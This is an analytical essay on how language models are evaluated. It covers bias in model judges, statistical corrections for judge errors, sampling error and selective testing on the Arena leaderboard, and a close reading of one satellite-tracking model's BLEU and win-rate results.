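Self-preference does most harm where people still do better work than models. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, whose tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on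 average. On tasks like these, a judge that favoured a model's work over a good employee's would often be wrong.

A model might prefer its own work to a better human version because it favours the familiar style, or because it can't recognise what makes the human version better. Using a judge model from a different developer would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. If no available model can recognise why the expert's work is better, the developer needs an expert, or at least a reference or rubric that an expert has written.

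Using several judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. In MedHELM, all three jurors were also among the nine models being graded. If each juror added 0.3 points to its own answers, the jury's average score for those answers would rise by 0.1 points, and the other six models would gain nothing.

### Preference leakage

A specialised model rarely judges itself, but developers may have trained it on answers written by its judge. Preference leakage is a judge's tendency to favour a related model, such as one trained on text from the judge or from another model in the same family.

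Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem in their 2025 paper *Preference Leakage*. They fine-tuned copies of two small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The same three large models then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. In most pairings, a judge gave a higher win rate to the model trained on its own answers than the other judge did. The effect was large between GPT-4o and Gemini but nearly absent between GPT-4o and Llama. It grew with the share of training answers that came from the judge, and it was stronger after ordinary fine-tuning than after the other training methods they tried.

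Leakage is harder to notice than self-preference because the judge and the model being judged have different names. Li and colleagues also found that judges were poor at recognising answers from models trained on text the judges had written, so asking a judge whether an answer looks familiar is not a useful check.

Swapping judges is a better test for bias. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one medical model on GPT's answers and another on Gemini's. The first model wins 60% of their comparisons with a GPT judge, but 44% with a Gemini judge. Both judges read the same answers, so answer quality cannot explain the 16-point gap. The average, 52%, is correct only if the two judges are biased by the same amount in opposite directions. The gap could also arise because the judges weight criteria such as caution and completeness differently. A sample of expert verdicts would show which judge is more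 accurate.

The direction of the likely bias affects how strong a result is as evidence. Sun and colleagues trained their medical model on conversations by ChatGPT and had GPT-4, from the same developer, grade the answers. Leakage should have raised the trained model's marks, but the model did slightly worse than the original, which makes it a little less likely that it had really improved. If the marks had gone up, readers would have had good reason to ask for a different judge.

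### Correcting a judge's win rate

Defenders of judge models can reply that a judge doesn't have to be right every time. If experts check a sample of its verdicts, the developer can measure how often it errs in each direction and correct the win rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

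Let W be the true win rate, which is the share of comparisons the model would win if experts judged them all. Let s be the share of true wins that the judge recognises as wins, and t the share of true losses that it recognises as losses. The judge reports a win in two situations. It correctly recognises a true win, which happens in s × W of all comparisons, or it mistakes a true loss for a win, which happens in (1 − t) × (1 − W). Its reported win rate P is therefore:

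P = s × W + (1 − t) × (1 − W)

Solving for W gives the correction:

W = (P + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

A judge might recognise 90% of a specialised model's true wins but only 50% of its true losses, perhaps because it favours the model's style. If the model and its baseline are equally good, the model should win 50 of 100 comparisons. The judge recognises 45 of those wins and counts 25 of the 50 losses as wins, so it reports a win rate of 70%. Correcting for these error rates gives (0.7 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50%.

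The same judge would report these win rates for other models:

| True win rate | Reported win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% |

A model that deserves to lose every comparison still gets a 50% win rate from the judge. Without correction, the reported win rate is too high when the true rate is below 83% and too low when it is above. Reported rates also span only 40 points, from 50% to 90%, so a reported rise from 60% to 70% represents a true rise of 25 points.

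### How many expert verdicts this takes

The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by s + t − 1, which is only 0.4 for this judge. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected win rate as:

Variance = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − W)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ + W² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of comparisons the judge makes, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true wins and true losses in the experts' sample. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

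With 500 test questions, the uncorrected 70% has a margin of error of about 4 points. The corrected 50% would have a margin of 10 points even if the developer knew s and t exactly. More questions reduce this part of the error cheaply, but the rest depends on how many comparisons the experts check. If they check 100 true wins and 100 true losses, that part alone gives a margin of 14 points, however many comparisons the judge makes.

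If the developer ignored the judge and calculated the win rate from 200 expert verdicts, the margin would be 7 points. For two equal models, this correction beats using the experts alone only if the judge is right more than 85% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate on wins and losses. GPT-4's agreement of 60% to 68% in dietetics and mental health was well below that threshold. The 5G judge would exceed it if its 92.4% applied equally to wins and losses.

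In another correction, experts judge a random sample of the comparisons in the test, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its win rate on the full test. If the win rate on the sample is 70% according to the judge and 50% according to the experts, the developer subtracts 20 points. Anastasios Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, and colleagues generalised this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference.

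The table shows how many expert verdicts each method needs for a margin of 5 points, assuming two equal models and unlimited judge comparisons.

| Method | Judge that recognises 90% of wins and 50% of losses | Judge that recognises 92.4% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 384 | 384 |
| Correction with s and t | about 1,630 | about 150 |
| Subtracting the average error | about 400 | about 120 |

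A good judge can save more than half of the experts' work, but a poor one saves none and can make matters much worse. At the pace of the fact-checkers in the Arena study, 384 verdicts would take 19 to 32 hours. Many developers could afford to pay experts for that time, so a direct comparison is often simpler than correcting a weak judge.

Lee and colleagues prefer the correction with s and t because it still works when the experts' sample has a different true win rate from the test. A developer might have expert verdicts on last year's model, which won 30% of its comparisons, and want to reuse them for a new model that wins 50%. Subtracting last year's average error would give the wrong result, because the judge's average error depends on the true win rate. But s and t would still apply if the judge treated wins and losses as it did before. When the experts judge a random sample of the current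 test, this advantage disappears and subtraction usually needs fewer verdicts.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 expert verdicts produce a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. The judge correctly identifies 90% of wins and 70% of losses and reports a win rate of 30%, which the formula corrects to zero. The interval is narrow partly because a win rate can't be negative. With the same judge and two equal models, 200 verdicts would give an interval about 18 points wide.

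### When the correction fails

Lee and colleagues tested their method on old Arena votes for six models. They used 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's errors and the rest to check the corrected win rates. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The correction brought the average error close to zero, but the confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. The next table shows how often the estimates put all six models in the right order.

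| Judge | Votes used for the correction | Right order without correction | Right order with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so a correction based on a small sample of votes added more noise than it removed. The correction helped when it used four times as many votes. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on one model's Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough to beat using the human votes alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

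These tests treated ordinary people's preferences as the truth. The formula corrects a judge's verdicts towards those of whoever supplied the sample, so a developer who corrects a medical judge with Arena votes gets an estimate of what Arena's voters would prefer. To correct for medical accuracy, the developer needs verdicts from doctors.

Experts also disagree with each other, although the method assumes that they agree or have settled their differences. In the dietetics study, two specialists chose the same answer only 75% of the time. If a single dietitian supplies each verdict, some of the judge's apparent errors are the dietitian's. Using several experts per comparison would help but multiply the cost. Where experts differ for good reasons, there may be no single true win rate to estimate.

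The correction is also useless if s + t is close to 1. For example, a judge that recognises 90% of wins and 10% of losses reports a 90% win rate for every model, so the true win rate can't be recovered from its verdicts.

For specialised models, the most likely failure is that s and t change between versions. Suppose a developer measures them at 90% and 50%, then fine-tunes the model again on more polished answers, and the judge now recognises only 40% of the model's losses. If the new version is exactly as good as the baseline, the judge reports a 75% win rate, which the old correction turns into 62.5%. The apparent lead comes entirely from the model's style. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's errors separately for groups such as short and long answers, which would catch some of these changes but requires enough expert verdicts in every group. It is safer to have experts check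 a fresh sample of comparisons whenever further training noticeably changes how the model writes.

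## How selection, sampling and bad votes change arena rankings

Even if every judge were an unbiased expert, a win rate would contain some error, because a test covers only a few of the questions that users might ask. A model that deserves to win half its comparisons will usually win slightly more or slightly fewer in any one test. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference:

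Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons. In about 95% of tests, the measured win rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. The table applies this to two models of similar quality. Its last two columns show how much better one model must be for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Comparisons | Standard error | 95% margin of error | True win rate needed | Equivalent rating gap |
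|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points | 64% | 100 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points | 56% | 43 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points | 53% | 22 |

Quadrupling the number of comparisons only halves the standard error. The top model on Arena's November leaderboard has a predicted win rate of 51% against the second, so it would take about 9,500 direct comparisons between them just to make the margin of error as small as the lead.

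The formula also assumes that every comparison uses a different question. If a judge compares the answers to the same 100 questions five times, the result is less precise than one from 500 different questions, because the repeats don't show how the models would do on other questions.

### The Slovene arena

An arena for one language or field has far fewer voters than a general one. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) adapted the open model Gemma 3 12B to Slovene and entered the result, GaMS3-12B, in an arena for Slovene speakers. The table shows six of the arena's entries on 13 January 2026.

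| Place | Model | Rating | Win rate, ignoring ties | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | GPT-4o | 1,030 | 59.0% | 181 |
| 7 | GaMS3-12B | 1,025 | 61.2% | 95 |
| 9 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,008 | 83.3% | 6 |
| 14 | GPT-5 Mini | 1,002 | 100% | 1 |
| 15 | Mistral Large 3 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 4 |
| 25 | Gemma 3 12B | 979 | 42.6% | 168 |

New models seem to start at 1,000 points, since a single win took GPT-5 Mini to 1,002. A model with no votes would therefore rank above Gemma 3 12B, which had 168 votes. Mistral Large 3's fifteenth place, after four votes, is almost no evidence of its quality. Gemini 3 Pro's five wins in six votes are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The standard error formula doesn't work for samples this small, and it gives an error of zero for GPT-5 Mini's one win.

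Vreš and colleagues warn that ratings based on few votes can mislead, and they expected Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to overtake their model, GaMS3, after more votes. They also conclude that GaMS3 performs about as well as GPT-4o. The data don't rule that out, but the two win rates differ by 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of at least 12 points, so either model could be clearly better. The evidence that GaMS3 improved on Gemma 3 12B is much stronger, because that gap is 18.6 points with a similar margin, although the two models may have faced different opponents.

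Two older Slovene models from the same team had win rates of 64.2% and 66.3%. Vreš and colleagues blame GaMS3's lower win rate on the machine-translated text in its training data. They may be right that its Slovene sounds less natural, but differences of three to five points could easily be due to chance.

The main Arena site is stricter and collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before listing it, according to its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

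### Private testing before release

More votes reduce chance error, but they don't correct for developers publishing only their best results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models, argued that Arena's practices had let a few large companies do this and had given them other advantages. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they acknowledge this.

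*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google were on the main Arena site between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. The researchers identified the models by asking each one who had made it, so the counts are approximate. Arena published scores only for released models, so a company could test many variants, release the best and keep the other scores private. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants made one model public, and it ranked second.

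LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. They said that large companies tested more because they built more models, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since the start of 2025. They also said the policy was not secret, because they had published it in March 2024.

Both sides have a point. The policy from LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, explained how it tested unreleased models. But it was only after the criticism that the operators promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, as LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now does. A small developer could reasonably have missed the option.

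Meta's entry also differed from the model the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised to appeal to voters. Arena then added the downloadable version and tightened its policy.

### The best of ten equal models

A developer can gain from private testing even if all the variants are equally good. Some will score too high by chance and others too low, and the developer releases the one with the highest score. With ten variants, that score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The table shows the expected win rate of the highest-scoring variant when every variant is as good as the baseline.

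| Variants tested | Average excess, in standard errors | 100 comparisons each | 500 comparisons each | 2,000 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 60.0% | 54.5% | 52.2% |

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. As Arena pointed out, the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise, but a developer who can choose the higher score benefits from that noise. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

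The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

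Arena's figure is a plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone. If 50 equally good variants each receive 3,000 votes, and a third of the votes are ties, the standard error formula implies that the top scorer gains about 12 points by chance. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 27 points in their scores, several times what chance produces with that many votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants. Arena argues that helping developers find the version people prefer is good, and for a general chatbot it often is. A hospital has less reason to welcome it, because the version voters like best may not be the most accurate.

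Arena also says that fresh votes soon remove the advantage. The developer chose the variant because of its early votes, so luck inflated those votes but not later ones. Suppose a model has a lucky 11-point advantage after 3,000 votes, and the site pools all its votes. The expected advantage falls to 5.5 points after 6,000 total votes and to 1.1 after 30,000. Discarding the first 3,000 votes would remove it immediately.

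This argument holds for scores inflated by luck, but fresh votes don't remove the benefit of tailoring a model to Arena's voters. They also arrive after the launch, when the press may already have reported the first score. Since September 2025, when Arena has tested a model anonymously before release, it has labelled the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

Arena did not adopt the critics' main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Under its current policy, developers can still test multiple variants and receive the results privately, so readers can't tell how many attempts preceded a published score. The practice is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

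### Unequal sampling and removed models

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On each company's busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small developer Reka. Arena replied that, as its policy explained, it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

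The two sides gave similar figures for the share of the data that involved open models, whose weights anyone can download. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and other open-weight models at 29.7%, or 38.6% in total, while Arena put the share at 40.9%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8%, but that figure covers only fully open-source models.

Unequal sampling makes some ratings more precise than others and gives some developers more data on what users ask. It doesn't necessarily bias the ratings, because the Bradley-Terry model allows for different numbers of comparisons. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to the most common kinds of comparison, which widened the margins of error and produced more shared ranks.

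Removing models can bias the rankings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones. A retired model's record is based on the questions people asked while it was active, and those questions change. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at Slovene but retired in 2023 would have had little chance to benefit from that increase.

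In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order. Ratings also become unreliable if removals leave two groups of models with no comparisons between them. These simulations show that removals can distort a ranking, but they don't measure how much removals distorted Arena's. Arena did not dispute this point in its reply. It promised clearer rules and has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025.

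### Tuning to Arena's questions

Finally, Singh and colleagues argued that developers could use Arena's data to train models to do well on Arena. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, the fixed test built from Arena prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
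|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 questions and no human voters, so the 112% improvement doesn't apply to the live site. This objection to the number is fair, but training on material from a test's own source can inflate a specialised model's win rate in the same way.

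New questions only partly protect the live site against tuning, because some prompts recur. In a sample of prompts that Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. Arena now limits how many votes it keeps on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The news site The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models match people's preferences. Singh and colleagues repeated all four criticisms at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later in 2025.

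### Careless and hostile votes

Some voters click at random, and others may want a particular model to win. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) tested how much such voters could distort the rankings. They treated 55,000 real Arena votes as correct, replaced some of them with bad votes and recalculated the ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | 10% random votes | 10% votes for the model |
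|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If 10% of votes are random, a model that would otherwise win 70% of its comparisons wins 68%. Because this affects all models, it shouldn't greatly change their order on average. The moves of five places are probably due more to chance, since the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons.

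Hostile votes are more dangerous because they all push in the same direction. If 10% of the votes in a model's comparisons always favour it, a 50% win rate becomes 55%, which raises its rating by 35 points. On the November leaderboard, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth.

Hiding the models' names only partly protects the rankings. A developer can recognise its own model's answers by calculating how likely the model was to write them, and Zhao and colleagues identified 91% to 100% of the three models' answers this way. In October 2024 they also used a program to submit 100 prompts and votes to the live site, and the program got past the site's bot checks. It voted for a tie each time to avoid affecting the ranking.

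Careless voters are hard to spot from single votes, because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and clear instructions, but their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to a kappa of 0.27. Looking for unusual patterns across all of a person's votes is easier, and in September 2025 Arena added a filter that does this.

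### How few votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. They estimated each vote's influence on the ratings, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to check whether the top model changed.

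| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games in the NBA | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena for questions about images | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, two versions of GPT-4 held first and second place. Removing two of the second-placed version's losses, one to the model ranked 43rd and one to the model ranked 45th, put it first. Such losses affect the rating strongly because the Bradley-Terry model gives a strong model almost no chance of losing to a much weaker one. A loss to an equal opponent, which has a 50% chance, lowers the rating about half as much.

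Huang and colleagues searched for the two votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two at random would rarely have the same effect. The top two models were also practically equal, so they should have been ranked as tied. MT-Bench's rankings were much harder to change, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully written questions. MT-Bench also compared only six models, so wider gaps between them could be part of the reason.

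Deliberate attacks need more votes than this, but still relatively few. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min's team in which adding a few hundred manipulated votes to 1.7 million real ones significantly changed the top ranks.

### What a tie means

Rating systems usually treat a tie as a sign that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of Arena data in which 30% to 40% of the votes were ties. They used four rating systems to predict each vote from the earlier ones. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings made the predictions 0.5% to 3% more accurate on average, even though the systems still had to predict ties.

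Ties depended more on the question than on the models. They were 37% more likely than average on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Models with similar arena ratings hardly tied more often than models further apart. The gain in accuracy is small, but the finding makes sense because two models that both give the correct boiling point of water will tie even if one is far better at chemistry.

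How a developer counts ties can change a model's win rate. Suppose a specialised model wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50. Its win rate is 55% if ties count as half a win and 60% if the developer leaves them out, as the Slovene arena does. The evidence that the model is better is almost the same either way, because leaving out half the comparisons also increases the standard error. Ties are useful to a buyer, who might choose the cheaper of two models that tie on most everyday questions. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately keeps this information.

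### Private comparisons of two models

A developer who compares one specialised model with one baseline avoids several of Arena's problems. Both models answer every question, so neither has more data or a record based on older questions. Strangers can't add votes, and an unusual loss to a third model can't affect the result. If the specialised model wins 55 comparisons and loses 45, someone would have to remove 11 of its wins to put the baseline ahead.

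When a company runs its own comparisons, sampling error and ties matter just as much as on Arena, and paid graders can be as careless as volunteers. Selection can be worse, because nobody outside the company sees the failed attempts. A developer who tries ten versions of a model with three sets of judge instructions and two baselines has 60 win rates to choose from.

In private testing, a second set of questions serves the same purpose as fresh votes. The developer uses it only once, after choosing the version, the judge's instructions and the baseline. If ten versions are all as good as the baseline, the highest-scoring one may score about 58% on the first 100 questions, but it will average 50% on new ones. The inflation is usually smaller when the versions are similar, because they tend to win and lose on the same questions. However, the second test corrects only for luck, not for the advantage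 of training on answers from the same source.

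## One model's BLEU gain and win rate examined

SSA-LLM-8B, the satellite-tracking model that Linghu and colleagues published in March 2026, was evaluated in a private comparison of this kind. It is a fine-tuned copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, and its only opponent on the 1,644 test questions was the original Qwen3-8B.

### The training data and the results

Linghu and colleagues sorted published literature on the model's field, space situational awareness, into a tree of topics. A language model then wrote questions of nine types, from telling two concepts apart to evaluating a whole system, and another step filtered out weak examples. Each type had its own guideline for answers. An answer about an algorithm, for instance, should give the overall idea, detailed steps, pseudocode and a complexity analysis.

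Training made five passes over the resulting 230,000 questions and answers, mixed with general examples. The test questions and their reference answers came from the same process as the training data.

Qwen3-8B can answer directly or reason step by step first, so there are two sets of results.

| | Qwen3-8B, direct | SSA-LLM-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | SSA-LLM-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
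| BLEU-1 | 21.33 | 52.08 | 20.75 | 57.23 |
| BLEU-4 | 4.97 | 19.26 | 5.77 | 22.16 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 42.31 | 53.03 | 45.30 | 54.62 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 23.67 | 32.62 | 24.61 | 34.30 |
| Win rate against Qwen3-8B in the same mode | | 82.21% | | 73.54% |

Linghu and colleagues infer from the BLEU gain that the model has domain knowledge and gives better-organised answers. They take the larger relative gains on longer runs of words to mean that the model has learned the field's style of expression. They consider the win rate complementary to BLEU. The win rate was lower with reasoning on, and they suggest this is because reasoning helps Qwen3-8B organise its existing general knowledge.

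The model probably learned something from 230,000 relevant examples, but the paper's only tests with an answer key or an automatic check are general ones, such as mathematics and exam questions. In direct mode, SSA-LLM-8B gained about three points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and lost seven on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Neither result shows how much it knows about satellites, so the evidence for that knowledge comes entirely from word overlap and the judge.

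The size of the improvement also differs between the two kinds of overlap score. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 both count matching single words, but in direct mode BLEU-1 rose by 144% and ROUGE-1 by only 25%.

### Separating length from wording

A change in answer length could produce this difference, because the two scores treat short answers differently. Let p be the share of an answer's words that match the reference, and let R be the length of the reference divided by the length of the answer. For an answer shorter than its reference, the formulas for the two scores become:

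BLEU-1 = p × exp(1 − R)

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + R)

Dividing one by the other removes p:

BLEU-1 ÷ F1 = (1 + R) × exp(1 − R) ÷ 2

The published scores therefore imply a value for R, which gives p. Linghu and colleagues report no answer lengths and do not make this calculation, so the figures below are inferred from their direct-mode scores.

| | Qwen3-8B | SSA-LLM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 ÷ F1 | 0.504 | 0.982 |
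| R | 2.13 | 1.04 |
| Answer length, compared with the reference | 47% | 97% |
| Brevity penalty | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Share of the answer's words that match (p) | 66% | 54% |
| Share of the reference's words that the answer covers | 31% | 52% |

On these figures, length explains the whole BLEU-1 gain. If Qwen3-8B had kept its 66% precision and written answers as long as SSA-LLM-8B's, it would have scored 64, which is higher than SSA-LLM-8B's actual 52. (SSA-LLM-8B's scores also fit answers slightly longer than the references, at 104%, with a precision of 52%. This makes no difference to the conclusion.)

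Precision can fall without the wording getting worse. A short answer can stick to the terms that any answer would need, while each further sentence may add something that isn't in the reference. The rise in coverage from 31% to 52% also counts in the model's favour if the extra material is correct. But Qwen3-8B might also cover more of the reference if it were simply asked for longer answers.

Length explains only part of the gain on longer runs of words. The brevity penalty multiplies every version of BLEU by the same factor, so its rise from 0.32 to 0.96 should triple them all. BLEU-1 rose 2.4-fold and BLEU-2 2.8-fold, but BLEU-3 rose 3.3-fold and BLEU-4 3.9-fold. After allowing for length, BLEU-4 is still about 29% higher. Linghu and colleagues are probably right that the model's phrasing moved closer to the references. Some of the matching phrases will be technical terms and others stock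 phrases of the model that generated the references, and BLEU counts both equally.

### How far to trust the estimate

The calculation treats each average as one typical answer, although answers vary. It also assumes that the BLEU and ROUGE programs count words in the same way, and the paper's results suggest that they don't. With reasoning on, SSA-LLM-8B has a BLEU-1 of 57.23 and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 54.62. Under the formulas above, BLEU-1 can never be higher than F1, either for one answer or for an average over many. The two programs must therefore split words, count matches or average differently, and they probably did so in direct mode too.

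Linghu and colleagues used the evaluation program EvalScope. EvalScope's *Arena Mode* includes sample scores for a model whose answers were far longer than the references, so the brevity penalty should not affect its BLEU scores. BLEU-1 should then equal ROUGE-1 precision, but BLEU-1 was 0.101 and ROUGE-1 precision was 0.115. For pairs of words, the two scores were almost identical (0.0807 and 0.0813). Answers often repeat single words but seldom repeat pairs, so this pattern would arise if the ROUGE program counted each distinct word only once, as some ROUGE programs do.

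That would allow a very different explanation, that SSA-LLM-8B raised its BLEU score by writing less. Suppose Qwen3-8B's answers had 900 words, 350 of them distinct, and the references had 300 words, 160 of them distinct. If they shared 108 distinct words, ROUGE-1 F1 would be 42%. If 192 of the 900 words matched under BLEU's rules, BLEU-1 would be 21%. These invented figures match the published scores, even though the answers are three times as long as the references.

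The two-word scores make this explanation less likely. If BLEU-2 combines one-word and two-word precision in the usual way, only about 7% of Qwen3-8B's word pairs matched (12.40² ÷ 21.33). F1 is always less than twice the precision, so long answers would have had a ROUGE-2 F1 of about 14% at most, but the published figure is 16.87%. Short answers are the better guess, though 47% is a rough estimate. Under either explanation, much of the BLEU-1 gain came from matching the references' length.

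### What the win rate measures

The judge was Qwen3-Max, a larger model from Alibaba. It chose the better answer, or a tie, based on professionalism, completeness and usability.

Linghu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 81.50% to 82.91% for the win rate. The standard error formula for 1,644 independent comparisons gives a wider interval, about 80.4% to 84.1%. An interval as narrow as theirs would normally need about 11,300 comparisons, or nearly seven per question.

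The likely reason is that the program counted some verdicts several times. EvalScope's *GeneralArena* lists five possible verdicts, which distinguish a slightly better answer from a significantly better one. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used the same scheme for Arena-Hard so that a big loss would lower a model's score more than a small one. Arena-Hard's scoring program counts a verdict of "significantly better" three times. Each question gets two verdicts, one for each order of the answers, so it can count up to six times.

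In one of EvalScope's sample results, some verdicts must also have counted more than once. The program compared two models on 12 questions in both orders, which makes 24 verdicts. If each counted once, the smallest win rate above zero would be half a win out of 24, or 2.1%, but the reported rate is 1.85%.

Repeated counting makes the interval too narrow and can also change the win rate. If a model wins 72 of 100 verdicts, 60 of them strongly, and loses 28, seven of them strongly, giving strong verdicts triple weight raises its win rate from 72% to 82%. Linghu and colleagues mention only three outcomes (A, B or a tie), so they may not have used this weighting. Either way, the lead is too large to be luck, because even the wider interval is well above 50%.

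Answer order probably isn't the explanation either. The paper doesn't describe swapping the answers, but EvalScope's arena mode judges every pair twice, reversing their order the second time, at least according to its current documentation.

Length and detail are harder to rule out because, if the estimate above is right, SSA-LLM-8B's answers were about twice as long as its opponent's, and completeness was one of the judge's three criteria. EvalScope by default instructs the judge to write its own answer first, correct mistakes in the others and value concise writing. Linghu and colleagues list neither accuracy nor concision among their criteria, although a judge might well treat an error as unprofessional.

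Li and colleagues raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate without giving it new knowledge, by telling it to explain things as thoroughly as possible. Its answers grew from 328 to 421 tokens, and its win rate against a fixed GPT-4 baseline rose from 23% to 30% with GPT-4 as the judge and from 28% to 41% with Claude 3 Opus. Telling it to be chatty also made the answers longer but hardly changed the win rate, so the judges seem to have rewarded detail more than length.

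For two equal models, the same shifts in the odds would raise a 50% win rate to 58% or 64%, well short of 82%. However, those judges are now old, and the detailed answers were only 28% longer than the ordinary ones.

### Why the two scores are not independent evidence

Linghu and colleagues present BLEU and the win rate as complementary views of the model. Two results support a conclusion much more strongly than one if they could have gone wrong for different reasons. Suppose each result is four times as likely if the model has learned about satellites as if it has learned only how the training answers look. If the results are independent, together they favour the first explanation by 16 to 1. If a change in the look of the answers would produce both results, the second adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

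The real case is somewhere in between, but there are reasons to think it is closer to 4 than to 16. SSA-LLM-8B trained on answers with the same guidelines, layout and typical length as the references, which raises BLEU. These features can also make an answer look more professional and complete to a judge, as they may have done for models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

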